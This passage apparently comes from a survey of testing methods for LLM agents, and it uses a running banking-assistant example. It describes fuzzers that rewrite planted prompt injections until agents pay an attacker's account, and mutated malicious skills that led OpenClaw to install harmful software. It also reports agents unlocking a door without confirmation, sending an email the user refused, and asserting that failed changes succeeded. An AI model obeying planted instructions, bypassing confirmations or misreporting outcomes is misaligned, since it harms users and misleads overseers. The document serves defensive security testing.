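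It is difficult to choose how much of each call to record. VeriGrey's recorder labels a call with its name and arguments. If the fuzzer compares full labels, two runs that differ by one word in an email to Dana have different sequences, and almost every message will seem worth keeping. If it compares only names, it can't distinguish a transfer to Dana from a transfer to a stranger.

### Two rounds on the banking assistant

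Suppose the attacker's goal is a payment to account X-901, which belongs to someone the user once paid. To keep the example short, the fuzzer compares only the names of the tools. The first three runs might go like this:

```
start    read_messages, find_payee, transfer_money, send_email
round 1  read_messages, find_payee, find_payee, transfer_money, send_email
round 2  read_messages, find_payee, find_payee, transfer_money, transfer_money, send_email
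```

At the start, the assistant ignores the planted instruction and pays Dana. In round 1, it reads a rewritten message and looks up Dana and then the owner of X-901, but still pays only Dana. The attack fails the end-state check both times, so a black-box fuzzer could not distinguish the two messages. VeriGrey can distinguish them because two look-ups in a row are a new transition, so it keeps the second message and allots it two rewrites.

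In round 2, the rewriting model receives feedback that the last message got the assistant as far as a look-up. It writes another version, and this time the assistant pays both people. The check finds the payment to X-901, so VeriGrey saves the message and moves on to the other goals.

The extra look-up in round 1 could have been chance, since the assistant may sometimes look up a second payee whatever the message says. VeriGrey runs each new message only once, so it can't rule this out. Mistaking chance for an effect of the message wastes a few rewrites but cannot create a false failure, because the end-state check still determines what counts as a success.

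### What VeriGrey found

Zhang and colleagues compared VeriGrey with a black-box fuzzer on all 97 user requests in AgentDojo. For each request, each method ran one campaign of up to 100 runs on each of three models, for 582 campaigns in total. The table shows the average share of attacker goals that a campaign achieved at least once.

| Model | Black-box, all | VeriGrey, all | Black-box, bank only | VeriGrey, bank only |
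|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 37.7% | 70.7% | 34.7% | 68.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 36.8% | 47.4% | 14.6% | 32.6% |
| Qwen-3 235B | 67.6% | 81.7% | 64.6% | 79.9% |

All three models date from 2025, but the results show that a search can make these agents take actions in the simulated bank that the user never asked for, and that VeriGrey did this better than the fuzzer it was compared with.

To find out why, Zhang and colleagues removed one part of VeriGrey at a time and repeated the GPT-4.1 campaigns. Without feedback from tool sequences, the share of goals achieved fell by 11.1 points, to 59.6 per cent. Without task-aware mutation, it fell by 25.8 points. (The paper gives the resulting rate as 44.0 per cent, which would be a fall of 26.7 points.) Task-aware mutation therefore mattered more than the feedback, even though the feedback is what makes VeriGrey a greybox fuzzer.

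Feedback helped more on the goals that AgentDojo classes as hard, which usually take more steps. Removing it halved the rate on those, from 43.3 to 21.6 per cent, but reduced the rate on easy goals only from 88.1 to 79.1 per cent. This makes sense because a long attack offers more partial progress to reward. VeriGrey uses tool sequences both to choose which messages to keep and to inform the model that rewrites them. The experiment removed both kinds of feedback together, so it does not show how much each contributed to the 11.1 points.

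### What the comparison leaves open

AgentVigil's code was not public, so Zhang and colleagues wrote their own black-box fuzzer inspired by it. Their version keeps every rewritten message and gives each one the same number of rewrites. It lacks AgentVigil's scoring and tree search, and it starts from a single template. AgentVigil starts from a varied collection, which gave it most of its advantage over hand-written attacks. The 33-point gap on GPT-4.1 was therefore measured against a simpler fuzzer, and AgentVigil itself might have done better.

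A goal also counts as achieved if just one run in the campaign achieves it. Campaigns had 8.7 goals on average, so each goal could receive about 11 of the 100 runs. Even if each run had only a 5 per cent chance of success, 11 runs would achieve the goal 43 per cent of the time. This does not explain why VeriGrey did better than the black-box fuzzer, which had the same number of runs, but it does mean that 70.7 per cent is not the rate at which individual attacks succeed. A saved message may also have worked only by luck. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) analysed a large public competition and found that successful attacks did not always work again on the same model. Saved messages therefore need to be run again, like any other failure found by search.

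The choice of rewriting model is harder to correct for. In each campaign, the same model ran the agent and wrote the messages. Qwen-3 235B had the highest rate, perhaps because it was the easiest to mislead, the best at writing misleading messages, or both. Hofer and colleagues found that stronger models write more effective attacks, but that models with more safety training sometimes refuse to write them. If a developer upgrades both the agent and the fuzzer to a new model and the failure rate falls, the agent may be safer, or the fuzzer may have stopped producing serious tests. The developer could tell which by using the same rewriting model for both versions and reporting how often it refuses.

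### Defences and working agents

How effective a defence appears can also depend on the strength of the fuzzer. Zhang and colleagues tested four defences with GPT-4.1 on 31 of the user requests. One defence, which repeats the user's request to the model after every tool result, cut the share of goals achieved from 41.2 to 17.4 per cent against the black-box fuzzer, but only from 69.7 to 65.2 per cent against VeriGrey.

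Two of the other defences worked much better. A classifier that stops the agent when it detects a planted instruction cut VeriGrey's rate to 21.6 per cent, but it also reduced the share of user requests the agent completed with no attack from 85.0 to 50.4 per cent. Limiting the agent to tools it had selected before reading any outside text cut VeriGrey's rate to 17.4 per cent and left ordinary performance almost unchanged. This limit would help less with the request to pay Dana, because the assistant needs `transfer_money` for the user's own task, so the harness would also have to check who receives the money.

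Zhang and colleagues then tested two agents that people use. The first was Gemini CLI, Google's coding agent, running Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash. The user asked it to fix a bug and then scan the result with an outside security tool, which the simulated attacker controlled. With an average of ten runs per goal, VeriGrey achieved nine of the ten attacker goals and the black-box fuzzer achieved six. They had set the agent to carry out every action without asking for approval, so a user with stricter settings would have had a chance to stop some of these attacks.

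The second was OpenClaw, the personal assistant that ASEval tested. Users extend it with skills, packages of written instructions and scripts that anyone can publish. Zhang and colleagues took ten malicious skills from the public registry. With each of three models, only one of the ten original skills led OpenClaw to do what the skill's author wanted. VeriGrey then had up to 20 runs per skill to find a variant that worked. It found one for all ten skills on Kimi-K2.5, nine on Claude Opus 4.6 and eight on GPT-5.2.

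These models were current in early 2026, so the weakness was not limited to the older models in the AgentDojo study. But eight of the ten skills had the same aim of getting the agent to install something harmful, so they were less varied than ten skills could have been. The OpenClaw study shows that rewriting a malicious skill makes it more dangerous, but it did not include a black-box fuzzer, so it does not show whether tool sequences helped.

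### Late-2026 models

As of early December 2026, no independent team appears to have published a replication of VeriGrey, and no one appears to have tested it on models released in the second half of the year. The closest evidence comes from two studies that used other methods.

*GreyZone* (Zhou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), which shares an author with VeriGrey, tested four red-teaming services, programs that write and run attacks automatically. The services attacked ten open-source agent applications in 46 scenarios, with three runs of each. Depending on the service, 21.0 to 25.4 per cent of runs ended in a verified violation. Together, the four services succeeded at least once in 18 of the 46 scenarios. The agents used GPT-4.1 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, which are small models and were no longer new when the study came out in November 2026.

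One of the ten applications was a banking assistant, and none of the 24 attacks on it succeeded. In one of them, the assistant read an invoice with a planted note, selected the attacker as the payee, and asked the user to confirm. The end-state check recorded a failed attack because the run ended before any money moved. A check at the payment function would have recorded nothing, since the assistant had not yet called it. Whether this counts as safe depends on whether a real user would have noticed the wrong name.

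VeriGrey achieved 68.1 per cent of goals in AgentDojo's bank with GPT-4.1. The contrast is large, but the tests were very different. AgentDojo's agent can transfer money without confirmation, and VeriGrey had 100 runs in which to refine its attacks after failures. In GreyZone, a service that planted text had one attempt per run and could not refine it. Zhou and colleagues caution that a negative result does not show that an agent is secure. They used only GPT models to write the attacks because some newer models may refuse.

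In *Climbing the Hill*, Yin, Jin and colleagues (2026) did test late-2026 models, but with an attacking model trained to write planted instructions. Two existing training methods achieved nothing against GPT-5.6 Luna or GPT-5.6 Terra, because every early attempt failed and the attacker had no successes to learn from. VeriGrey's tool sequences address this problem. Yin and colleagues instead trained the attacker against a series of increasingly resistant models. It then succeeded on 18.3 per cent of single attempts against GPT-5.6 Terra, and at least one of ten attempts succeeded in 45.0 per cent of cases. Against GPT-6 Luna, which it had not trained against, the ten-attempt figure was 47.3 per cent.

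Planted instructions are therefore still a problem for at least some recent models. It is unknown whether a fuzzer would find such instructions in 100 runs. Hofer and colleagues' search, which is closer to fuzzing, succeeded on only about 5 per cent of attempts against GPT-5, a model from 2025.

Testers also can't save money by fuzzing a weak model and reusing the results on a stronger one. In the public competition, none of the attacks that had worked on Qwen3 VL 235B worked on Claude Opus 4.5, but the 44 attacks that had worked on Opus 4.5 succeeded between 44 and 81 per cent of the time on the other models. A new model may therefore resist a collection of old attacks only because those attacks were found on weaker models.

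### Harm without an attacker

VeriGrey starts every campaign with a planted instruction, so its results show how easily someone can mislead an agent. They don't measure how often the banking assistant would mix up two payees called Dana when nobody is trying to deceive it. AgentDojo's attack checks also test only whether the attacker's goal was met. If a planted message confused the assistant and it paid Omar Haddad, the check for a payment to X-901 would record a failed attack.

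Some results suggest that such side effects could be common. On the 31 requests used to test defences, the GPT-4.1 agent completed the user's task in 85.0 per cent of runs with no attack, and in 42.2 per cent while VeriGrey was attacking it. In the additional failures, the agent may have harmlessly done nothing or may have done something the user did not want, and the completion rate doesn't distinguish between these outcomes.

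Fuzzing can also look for harm directly, without an attacker. In *No Attack Required*, Li, Wen and colleagues (2026) fuzzed the user's side of the conversation for 402 OpenClaw skills whose instructions contained safety rules, such as asking before deleting a file. Their fuzzer, SEFZ, turns each rule into a forbidden path through the trace. For the banking assistant, a rule that every payment needs confirmation would forbid any path from the user's request to `transfer_money` without a confirmation in between.

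SEFZ uses the same path to guide the search. A run scores a third if it handles the user's input, two-thirds if it also reaches the guarded action, and one if it reaches that action without the required confirmation. A correctly confirmed payment to Dana would therefore score two-thirds. That run is safe, but it is a better starting point for finding an unconfirmed payment than one in which the assistant only reads messages.

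Li and colleagues found violations in 120 of the 402 skills (29.9 per cent), using Claude Sonnet 4.6. In one case, the user asked a smart-home agent to unlock the front door, and it did so without asking for the confirmation the skill required. In another, the agent showed the user a draft email and asked for approval, then sent it even though the user refused.

As with VeriGrey, the quality of the rewriting mattered most. On a sample of 50 skills, the full system found violations in 17. It found them in 12 without feedback to the rewriting model, in 11 when it chose what to try next at random, and in 8 when fixed paraphrase templates replaced the language model. The sample is small, so the difference between 12 and 11 could easily be chance.

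The 29.9 per cent is the share of skills in which a search found at least one violation, and an ordinary user would meet violations less often. SEFZ ran each input three times and merged the traces, so a violation in one run was enough, and a merged trace could in principle contain a path that no single run followed. In some requests, the user also invented an emergency or claimed that someone else had already given approval. Li and colleagues count these requests as benign because the user isn't trying to take control of the agent, but lying about having permission tests the agent differently from simply asking for a payment. They reported serious, previously unknown violations in 26 skills, and maintainers or the platform had confirmed problems in 3 of those skills by the time they submitted the paper.

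*The Blind Spot of Agent Safety* (2026) supports the broader point using a fixed benchmark instead of a fuzzer. Each task starts by giving a computer-operating agent a harmless instruction, and the danger appears only as the agent works. All the types of agent it tested had serious weaknesses, and their safety training mostly took effect in the first few steps, before the danger appeared.

The model was only partly at fault in the front door case. The skill's confirmation script treated a missing answer as a yes, and a second command, which the agent used, opened the lock without asking. Both faults were in the skill's own code, so testing the tools with a fuzzer such as *ChainFuzzer* (2026) would be a more direct way to look for them.

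## What does fuzzing the tools themselves add?

The smart-home agent unlocked the front door without asking because of faults in its skill's code. A test of the whole agent exposes such a fault only when the model happens to call the code in the wrong way, so testing the code directly is often quicker. Testers can fuzz a single tool, meaning its code and the documentation that the model reads. They can also look for chains in which one tool passes something dangerous to another, or corrupt the responses that tools return and see how the agent handles them.

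Classical fuzzing works better on a tool than on a whole agent because a tool, like the harness, is ordinary code. A fuzzer can call `transfer_money` directly with an amount of −40, which careless code might treat as a payment from Dana to the user. It can also make far more calls, because no model has to run. One recent tool fuzzer, ToFu, made a median of at least 43 calls a second, while VeriGrey had only 100 runs of the agent for an entire campaign. The oracle is still a problem, because a tool can do harm without crashing. A fuzzer that bypasses the model also can't show whether the model would ever call the tool with an amount of −40.

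### Documentation that misleads the model

The only information a model gets about a tool is its name, description and list of arguments. If the description of `transfer_money` doesn't specify whether amounts are in pounds or pence, the model might enter 4,000 and send Dana £4,000 instead of £40, even though the code works as its developers intended.

Milev, Balunović and colleagues (2025) introduced ToolFuzz, a fuzzer for errors of this kind. They had run American Fuzzy Lop, a well-known conventional fuzzer, on an agent's tool for several hours, and it produced no input that an agent would realistically send. ToolFuzz therefore combines fuzzing with a language model that writes plausible user requests.

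To find crashes, ToolFuzz first fuzzes the tool alone, using the tool's code to work out the input format. A language model then writes a user request that should lead to the failing input, and ToolFuzz runs the agent on that request to check whether the tool fails. In the paper's example, a map-search tool rejects queries of 100 characters or more, a limit its documentation doesn't mention, so a request containing a long list of addresses makes it fail.

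ToolFuzz looks for wrong answers by checking a metamorphic relation, that requests with the same meaning should lead to the same tool calls and the same results. The map tool violated this relation when it found ten supermarkets near San Jose but no grocery stores. In a third check, a language model compares the agent's reply with the answer that a model most often gives without the tool. ToolFuzz reports an error only if all three checks fail. The third check was partly meant to catch agents that are wrong in the same way every time, but because the other two must also fail, it can only reduce the number of errors reported. An assistant that always confused pounds with pence would make consistent calls, so ToolFuzz would not report it.

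Milev and colleagues ran ToolFuzz on 32 public tools from LangChain, a popular agent framework, and 35 tools of their own, with agents based on GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini. For comparison, they had GPT-4o write test requests directly, with and without access to the tool's code. ToolFuzz found 41 distinct crashes with 3,297 requests, while the simpler methods found 38 and 42 with 28,824 and 20,440 requests. Its advantage was much larger on wrong answers, where it found 622 genuine errors and the simpler methods found 11 and 15. It also raised 534 false alarms, 46 per cent of everything it flagged.

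One genuine error involved a tool for searching PubMed, a database of medical papers. The user asked for papers from 2020, and the tool returned one from September 2024. PubMed accepts date limits in a special format, but the tool's documentation did not describe that format, so the model put "2020" among the ordinary search words. Rewriting the documentation fixed the search.

A language model can also use the failing requests to rewrite documentation. On a set of file-management tasks, this raised a GPT-4o-mini agent's success rate with one group of tools from 22.2 to 33.4 per cent, but rewriting the documentation without the failing requests raised it to as much as 31.9 per cent. These are old models, and the study measured correct answers, not safety. ToolFuzz also doesn't distinguish between a vague description of a search tool, which wastes time, and a vague description of a payment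 tool, which could cost money.

### Treating the model's arguments as untrusted input

A harness can check that a tool call has the right format, but the values in it may have come from an attacker's email. *ToFu* (Ananto, Prevost-Avenel and colleagues, 2026) therefore treats every argument that a model writes as untrusted, much as web developers treat input from a public form. In all six agent frameworks tested, an attacker could control both the choice of tool and its arguments. The paper's fuzzer bypasses the agent's model and sends hostile arguments straight to the tool.

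Many of the resulting faults look like normal runs. A tool documented as reading files "within the workspace" might read a file elsewhere on the computer and return its contents without an error. To catch this, ToFu takes its oracle from the documentation, which describes what each argument is for:

1. GPT-4.1 reads the tool's description, matches its arguments to a fixed list of 74 security checks, and writes about 11 starting inputs.
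2. A conventional coverage-guided fuzzer changes those inputs for 60 seconds, without using a model.
3. Where ToFu can observe the running code, it records events such as files opened, network connections made and commands started, and compares them with what the checks allow. Where it can't, it looks for hostile inputs that the tool accepted when it should have rejected them.

The language model helps to choose the checks, but fixed code applies them.

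Ananto and colleagues ran ToFu on 273 open-source servers that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting tools to agents. The servers listed 3,405 tools, but only about 1,500 ran in a typical campaign. ToFu reported 508 possible bugs. Manual review rejected 103 and merged 152 duplicates, leaving 253 bugs in 118 of the servers.

In 64 of the 253 cases, a caller could reach files outside the permitted folder. Another 15 involved forbidden network requests, leaked data or operating-system commands. In 173 cases (68 per cent), the tool repeated hostile text in its output or logs without making it safe. These are less alarming because the text does harm only if another program or a person later misinterprets it.

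The documentation determines which checks make sense. When ToFu ran without a language model to choose the checks, its count of possible bugs fell from about 430 to 311, and the count of those involving files outside the permitted folder fell from about 100 to zero. Running all 74 checks on every tool more than doubled the number of reports, but over 90 per cent of the reports on the additional tools it flagged were false alarms. Some tools are meant to do dangerous things, so the reviewers didn't count it as a bug when a tool for running scripts ran a script.

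Fuzzing ordinary code still involves chance. Three runs of ToFu with identical output from the language model reported 436, 428 and 427 possible bugs, but only 342 appeared in all three runs. A developer who repeats a 60-second test after a repair could therefore see a bug disappear by chance. Replaying the input that triggered the bug is a safer check.

Running ToFu for 24 hours on 34 servers added only 22 bugs to the 231 it had found in the first 60 seconds. A more serious limit was that many tools never reached their main code, because they needed an account, a password or a database that the test didn't have. ToFu also tests one call at a time, so it can miss a fault that appears only after an earlier call has changed something. Its coverage measure counts the code executed inside a tool, not the states in which the tool can leave, for example, a bank account.

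Fuzzing a tool can be dangerous. Four of the servers affected the computer running the tests. One deleted files outside its workspace, and another closed terminal sessions it had not opened. Ananto and colleagues used an isolated environment partly for this reason.

For the banking assistant, a fuzzer of this kind might find that `transfer_money` accepts a negative amount. But it would have no basis for flagging a £40 payment to account X-901, because X-901 is a real account and the tool's documentation doesn't record whom the user meant to pay.

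### Working backwards from a dangerous function

Tools that work properly alone can be dangerous in combination. In an example from *ChainFuzzer*, a user asks an agent to find a patch for a bug. The agent searches the web, downloads a file, saves it and runs it. Each step is reasonable for the task, but together they let text written by a stranger run as a program.

VeriGrey rewards new sequences of tools when they happen to appear. ChainFuzzer instead uses the tools' source code to decide in advance which sequences to test:

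1. **Find the dangerous functions.** It searches the code for functions that run commands or programs, fetch web addresses, fill in templates or query databases. It keeps a tool only if the tool's inputs can affect the dangerous call.
2. **Work backwards.** It links two tools if the output of one fits the input of the other, or if one saves something that the other can read later. A language model discards chains that no realistic task would need.
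3. **Repair the prompt.** A language model writes a step-by-step request for the chain, and ChainFuzzer runs the agent on it. If the agent skips a step or uses the wrong file, the model edits the part of the request that caused the problem. The request is ready once the agent follows the chain five times in a row.
4. **Check the effect.** ChainFuzzer places a harmful test value in the user's message or in outside content, then checks what happens at the dangerous function. If the model refuses, ChainFuzzer varies the form of the test value and tries again until it succeeds or reaches a limit.

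The ChainFuzzer study covered 20 popular open-source agent applications, which ran GPT-5.1 and had 998 tools in total. ChainFuzzer found 199 tools with dangerous functions and 2,388 candidate chains, and wrote reliable prompts for 2,213 of those chains. It confirmed 365 vulnerabilities in 19 of the 20 applications. Of these, 302 needed several tools, so testing each tool separately would have missed them. The study took 68 hours and used 120.8 million tokens, or about 331,000 per vulnerability.

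Manual checks of 200 chains found that 183 were correct at every link. However, ChainFuzzer used a weaker standard for counting the 121 vulnerabilities that involved running commands as "confirmed". It required only that the test value reached the function that runs the commands. For the other types, it also looked for evidence such as a changed database result or a request to a forbidden address.

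On the sample of 200 chains, the agent completed the chain in 27.05 per cent of runs with the initial prompts and 95.45 per cent with the repaired prompts. This is good evidence that prompt repair works. Without it, ChainFuzzer confirmed 96 vulnerabilities instead of 365.

### Would an ordinary user follow the same chain?

The 95.45 per cent doesn't measure how often ordinary users would encounter these chains. Even the initial prompts were step-by-step instructions written to produce a particular sequence of tools, and they usually failed. A person who simply asked for help with a task might trigger the same chain much less often, or never. To measure that rate, a tester would have to collect ordinary requests and run the agent on them without repairing the wording.

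How much this matters depends on who the attacker is. In 225 of the 365 vulnerabilities, the harmful value came from the user. A malicious user can refine a prompt just as ChainFuzzer does, so a refined prompt is a fair test. The threat is most serious when the agent runs on a company's server, because people who use an agent on their own computer can usually run the same commands without it.

In the other 140, the harmful value came from outside content, such as a web page. The user is presumably not the attacker here, but ChainFuzzer tuned the user's request to make the agent follow the chain. An attacker who controls only that content would have to wait for someone to make a request that triggers the chain, so these vulnerabilities may be harder to exploit than the success rate suggests.

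A developer doesn't need to know the rate before fixing the code. If downloaded text can reach a function that runs programs, a check at that function protects against prompts that nobody has tried yet. The rate matters more for deciding which fixes are urgent and for claims about how safe the agent is in normal use.

ChainFuzzer's list of dangerous functions also reflects traditional software security, so a transfer to a stranger would not trigger any of its checks. To catch one, a tester of the banking assistant would have to add `transfer_money` to the list and write an oracle that compares the payee with the user's request.

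### When tools fail and the task fails with them

A tool can mislead an agent without any attacker, for example by returning an outdated balance or no response. Fault injection deliberately causes such failures. ReliabilityBench used it alongside reworded tasks, but with hand-picked faults.

Iannillo, Owotogbe and colleagues (2026), in *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults*, based their injected faults on failures that developers had reported. They collected 57,240 discussions from 1,774 open-source MCP projects and used GPT-4o to classify them. Their program, MCP-Injector, sits between the agent and its tools and reproduces the mixture of faults found in those discussions. About 71 per cent are explicit error messages, and the others include wrong values, badly formed results, delays and missing responses.

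The experiment used two open models, gpt-oss-20B and gpt-oss-120B, with three agent frameworks and 25 tasks. Over 1,350 runs, including fault-free controls, the average task-completion score fell from 8.08 to 3.23 out of 10 when faults were present. The larger model coped with faults no better than the smaller one, although the results were too uncertain to rule out a modest advantage. The choice of framework may have mattered more than model size, but the evidence for that was also weak.

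These scores measure whether agents complete their tasks, not whether they act unsafely. If the bank's payment service never responds, the assistant should stop and tell the user, even though this would earn it a low score for task completion. Over 90 per cent of the faults in the mixture were permanent, so agents often faced a tool that would never recover. Developers are more likely to report persistent faults than brief ones, so Iannillo and colleagues describe their mixture as a stress test.

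A high score can also hide a problem. One agent calculated every answer to a unit-conversion task from memory instead of using the tools. It scored 9.8 for fulfilling the task and 1.2 for using tools appropriately. Agents did this in 27 runs with faults, but also in 21 matching runs without them, so the faults were not the main cause.

*AgentCheck* (Mazumder and Lia, 2026) makes it easier to trace a failure to its cause. It records every tool response in a normal run, then repeats the run with one response changed. Calls the agent didn't make the first time go to the real tools. After a repair, the developer can replay the same fault to see whether the agent now handles it, though one successful replay could be luck.

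AgentCheck has 120 scenarios covering 12 types of fault, divided equally among failed tools, bad data and security. Mazumder and Lia tested five agents based on Gemini, DeepSeek, Llama and GPT-4.1 mini. The agents passed 92 per cent of the scenarios with failed tools but only 47.5 per cent of those with bad data. In one bad-data scenario, the user asked for India's current population and the tool returned the 2011 census figure. The tool's response included the year, but three of the five agents presented the figure as current.

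When tool calls timed out, retrying them raised the Llama agent's success rate from 30 to 100 per cent. Retrying did not help when a tool returned old data, because the response was normal and there was no error to trigger a retry.

### When faults cause repeated or unauthorised actions

An agent can safely retry a lookup of a population figure, but retrying a payment can pay Dana twice if the first payment went through and only the bank's reply was lost. AgentCheck's timeout scenarios wouldn't reveal the second payment, because they test whether the agent admits the failure and avoids inventing a result. MCP-Injector would often miss it too, because its error messages and missing responses replace the call to the tool, so the original action never happens and a retry can't duplicate it.

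Xu (2026), in *Idempotency Is Not Recovery*, tested this case directly. An operation is idempotent if repeating it has no further effect. A bank can make transfers idempotent by giving each one an identifier and ignoring any later request with the same identifier. Xu compared a simple harness with a fuller one that checked authorisation, recorded each action before sending it, used such identifiers, and, after a failure, asked the target system what had happened. A separate record in the target system counted the actions that actually took place.

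| Fault | Unsafe result | Simplest harness | Full harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invalid authorisation | Unauthorised action | 100 of 100 | 0 of 100 |
| Crash or repeated delivery | Repeated action | 117 of 200 | 0 of 200 |
| Lost or delayed response | Repeated action | 66 of 100 | 0 of 100 |

The 66 per cent figure depends on which operations were chosen. With the simplest harness, adding an alert and updating a support ticket were repeated every time. Changing the status of a case was never repeated, because the target system accepted the change only from a particular earlier status. A bank transfer without an identifier would be more like adding an alert, since the bank would have no reason to reject a second one.

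When Xu turned off the step that queried the target system, the harness still repeated no actions, but after every crash that followed a completed action, it could not determine whether the action had taken effect. In the banking example, Dana would not be paid twice, but the assistant could not reliably tell the user whether she had been paid at all.

The full harness ran at about one-seventh of the speed of the simplest one, and when Xu made it fail to save its records, it left 75 of 100 actions unresolved. Checking authorisation alone blocked the unauthorised actions without slowing the harness down.

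Xu recorded 96 model responses from 24 cases in advance and reused them throughout, so no model decided whether to retry. The results therefore describe the harness and don't measure how often a real model would retry a payment. Because the model's output was fixed, Xu could confidently attribute a repeated action to the harness. The 7,513 trials on each of two operating systems reused the same responses, so they amount to far fewer than 7,513 independent cases.

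AgentCheck's security scenarios did involve live models. They tested whether false or malicious tool responses and descriptions led to unsafe behaviour, and the agents passed 92 per cent of them. The agents did worst on data theft, failing 11 of the 50 runs that contained a planted instruction to send information to an outside address. None of the repairs that Mazumder and Lia tried was designed to prevent data theft.

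### Did the agent ignore the evidence, or never see it?

Suppose `transfer_money` reports success but no money moves, and the assistant tells the user that Dana has been paid. The assistant may have seen the unchanged balance and ignored it, or it may never have checked. A test that records only the false statement can't distinguish these two faults.

He, Dong and colleagues (2026) examined this problem in *SSCBench*, using τ-bench's simulated shop and airline. They injected four types of fault into 120 cases, for 1,191 runs in all. Each case had to give the agent a legitimate way to discover the truth before relying on the false information. They then checked each trace to see whether the agent had done so.

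In the fault closest to the failed payment, the airline's system confirmed a change to a reservation but did not make it. In the main analysis of 141 runs, agents relied on the false confirmation in 101, a failure rate of 72 per cent. Only 44 of those agents ever saw the unchanged reservation, and only 17 saw it before relying on the confirmation, so agents went ahead despite having seen evidence to the contrary in just 17 runs. In 14 of those, the agent still maintained at the end that the change had gone through.

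The models differed greatly in when they saw the real reservation, relative to the first time they used the information:

| Model | Before | After | Never |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| DeepSeek Flash | 83% | 3% | 13% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 8% | 80% | 12% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 4% | 22% | 74% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0% | 0% | 100% |

GPT-5.6 Luna relied on the false confirmation in one of its 29 runs, while GPT-5.6 Terra and DeepSeek V4 Pro did so in every run. Never checking is a fault in an agent, especially one that handles payments, but its developers could fix it by having the harness read the account after every transfer. That fix wouldn't help an agent that ignores what it reads.

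Small details of the test also affected the result. When He and colleagues removed a cue that prompted agents to read the reservation again, the number of runs in which agents relied on the false confirmation rose from 76 to all 115 of those compared. A tester who left out the cue would have measured how agents behave without the evidence, and could easily have mistaken that for how they respond to the evidence.

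Automated judges did not reliably identify when an agent began relying on false information. He and colleagues compared several judges with human labels on 120 traces. One of the better judges detected reliance with an F1 score of 82 per cent, but found the exact step where it began in only 45 of 88 cases. It also wrongly reported reliance in 16 of 30 runs where the agent had received false information but had not relied on it.

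## What would it mean to have covered an agent's behaviour?

He and colleagues had to check whether an agent had seen the evidence before they could tell whether it had ignored it. Coverage measures apply the same kind of check to a whole test suite. The tester lists what should happen at least once during testing and counts how much of it did. For `approve`, the list was the function's lines and branches. Nobody has settled what belongs on the list for an agent, and proposals range from the tools it can call to the sentences in its written instructions.

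### Full branch coverage without the model

Suppose the banking assistant's harness blocks a transfer unless the user named the payee. A tester replaces the model with a script that requests one payment to Dana and one to a stranger, then ends with a reply. The script exercises every line of the loop and both branches of the rule, so branch coverage is 100 per cent even though the real model has not run. *Automated structural testing of LLM-based agents* (Kohl, Kruse and colleagues, 2026) describes a method of this kind from BMW and Amazon Web Services.

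Running the real model would add little to the coverage figure, because the same line of the harness runs every tool call, harmless or harmful. Coverage also counts only code that exists, so it could be 100 per cent even if the developers had forgotten to write the rule.

Low branch coverage is more informative, because a check that no test has run could be broken without anyone noticing. Xiong, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Complex Agents, Shallow Tests*, examined the developers' own tests for ten popular open-source agents, including OpenClaw. On average, the tests executed 44 per cent of the lines of harness code that depend on the model's output, ranging from 5 per cent in RD-Agent to 93 per cent in Kimi Code. Xiong and colleagues credit Kimi Code's result to reusable helpers that build realistic fake model replies and servers, which make it easier for tests to reach code deep inside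 the harness.

They also sampled 700 conditions from this code and sorted them by purpose. A condition is fully covered if the tests have produced each of its possible outcomes. Only 25.57 per cent of the conditions were fully covered, and the tests never reached 49.86 per cent of them. Coverage was worst for orchestration, the code that decides which step or agent comes next, where 14.29 per cent of the 98 conditions were fully covered and 63.27 per cent were never reached. Conditions that handle tool calls did better, with 38.18 per cent fully covered, probably because a tool call has a fixed format that developers can easily imitate, whereas orchestration depends on what happened earlier in the run.

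The sample included 30 policy guards, which allow or block an action. The tests fully covered 15 of them. Each of the other 15 had at least one outcome that never occurred in a test, and that outcome could be blocking a dangerous action.

### Neuron coverage

In the late 2010s, researchers tried to extend coverage into the model itself. A neural network computes its output with many small units called neurons, and neuron coverage is the share of them that at least one test activates above a chosen threshold. Like line coverage, it counts which parts the tests reached, but the model's choice depends on how strongly many neurons are active together, so two messages could activate the same set of neurons and lead to different payees. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) points out that even developers can't interpret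 the internal mechanisms of frontier systems, so testers mainly observe how a system behaves on selected inputs. Outside testers also can't see the neurons of a closed model. Newer proposals measure coverage from traces instead.

### AgentAssay's five measures

In AgentAssay, Bhardwaj defines five coverage measures and combines them into one score. The table applies them to an imaginary test suite for the banking assistant.

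| Measure | Formula | Banking assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Tools | tools called ÷ tools available | 4/4 = 100% |
| Decision paths | distinct paths seen ÷ estimated number of paths | 40/52 = 77% |
| Abstract states | 1 − e^(−states seen/λ) | 5 seen, λ = 8: 46% |
| Parameter boundaries | boundaries tried ÷ all boundaries | 1/4 = 25% |
| Models | models tested ÷ models supported | 1/1 = 100% |

One payment to Dana is enough for full tool coverage, since the agent calls all four tools to make it. A decision path is the sequence of actions and tools in a trace, without the arguments.

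An agent's full state includes the whole conversation, so the tester has to reduce it to a few facts. Here, those are whether the assistant has looked up a payee, sent money and sent an email, which gives eight possible states. The constant λ is the number of states the tester expects for this type of agent. Even a suite that reached all eight states would score only 63 per cent. Setting λ to 4 would raise the example suite's score from 46 to 71 per cent without any new tests. Bhardwaj acknowledges that choosing λ is circular, because the tester needs test results to set it.

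The boundaries in this example are the smallest and largest payments the bank accepts and the smallest and largest numbers of messages the assistant can request. The suite has tested only the smallest payment, one penny.

The overall score is the geometric mean of the five measures (the fifth root of their product), which is 62 per cent here. Bhardwaj chose it because a zero on any measure makes the overall score zero, so a team can't hide a complete gap behind good results elsewhere. But this also means that one trivial test can change the score sharply. Without the penny payment, boundary coverage would be zero, and the overall score would be 0 instead of 62 per cent.

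If the assistant pays £40 to a stranger instead of Dana, none of the five measures changes, because the run uses the same tools in the same order, passes through the same abstract states, and involves no extreme amount. The tester could make the unsafe run reach a new state by adding a fourth fact to the state, whether all payments went to people the user named, but would first have to think of this kind of harm.

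### Estimating the paths nobody has seen

The number of tools is known, but the number of possible paths is not. AgentAssay estimates it with Chao1, a formula that ecologists use to estimate how many species live in an area from a sample of animals. If many species turned up only once, there are probably others that didn't turn up at all:

estimated total = paths seen + (paths seen once)² ÷ (2 × paths seen twice)

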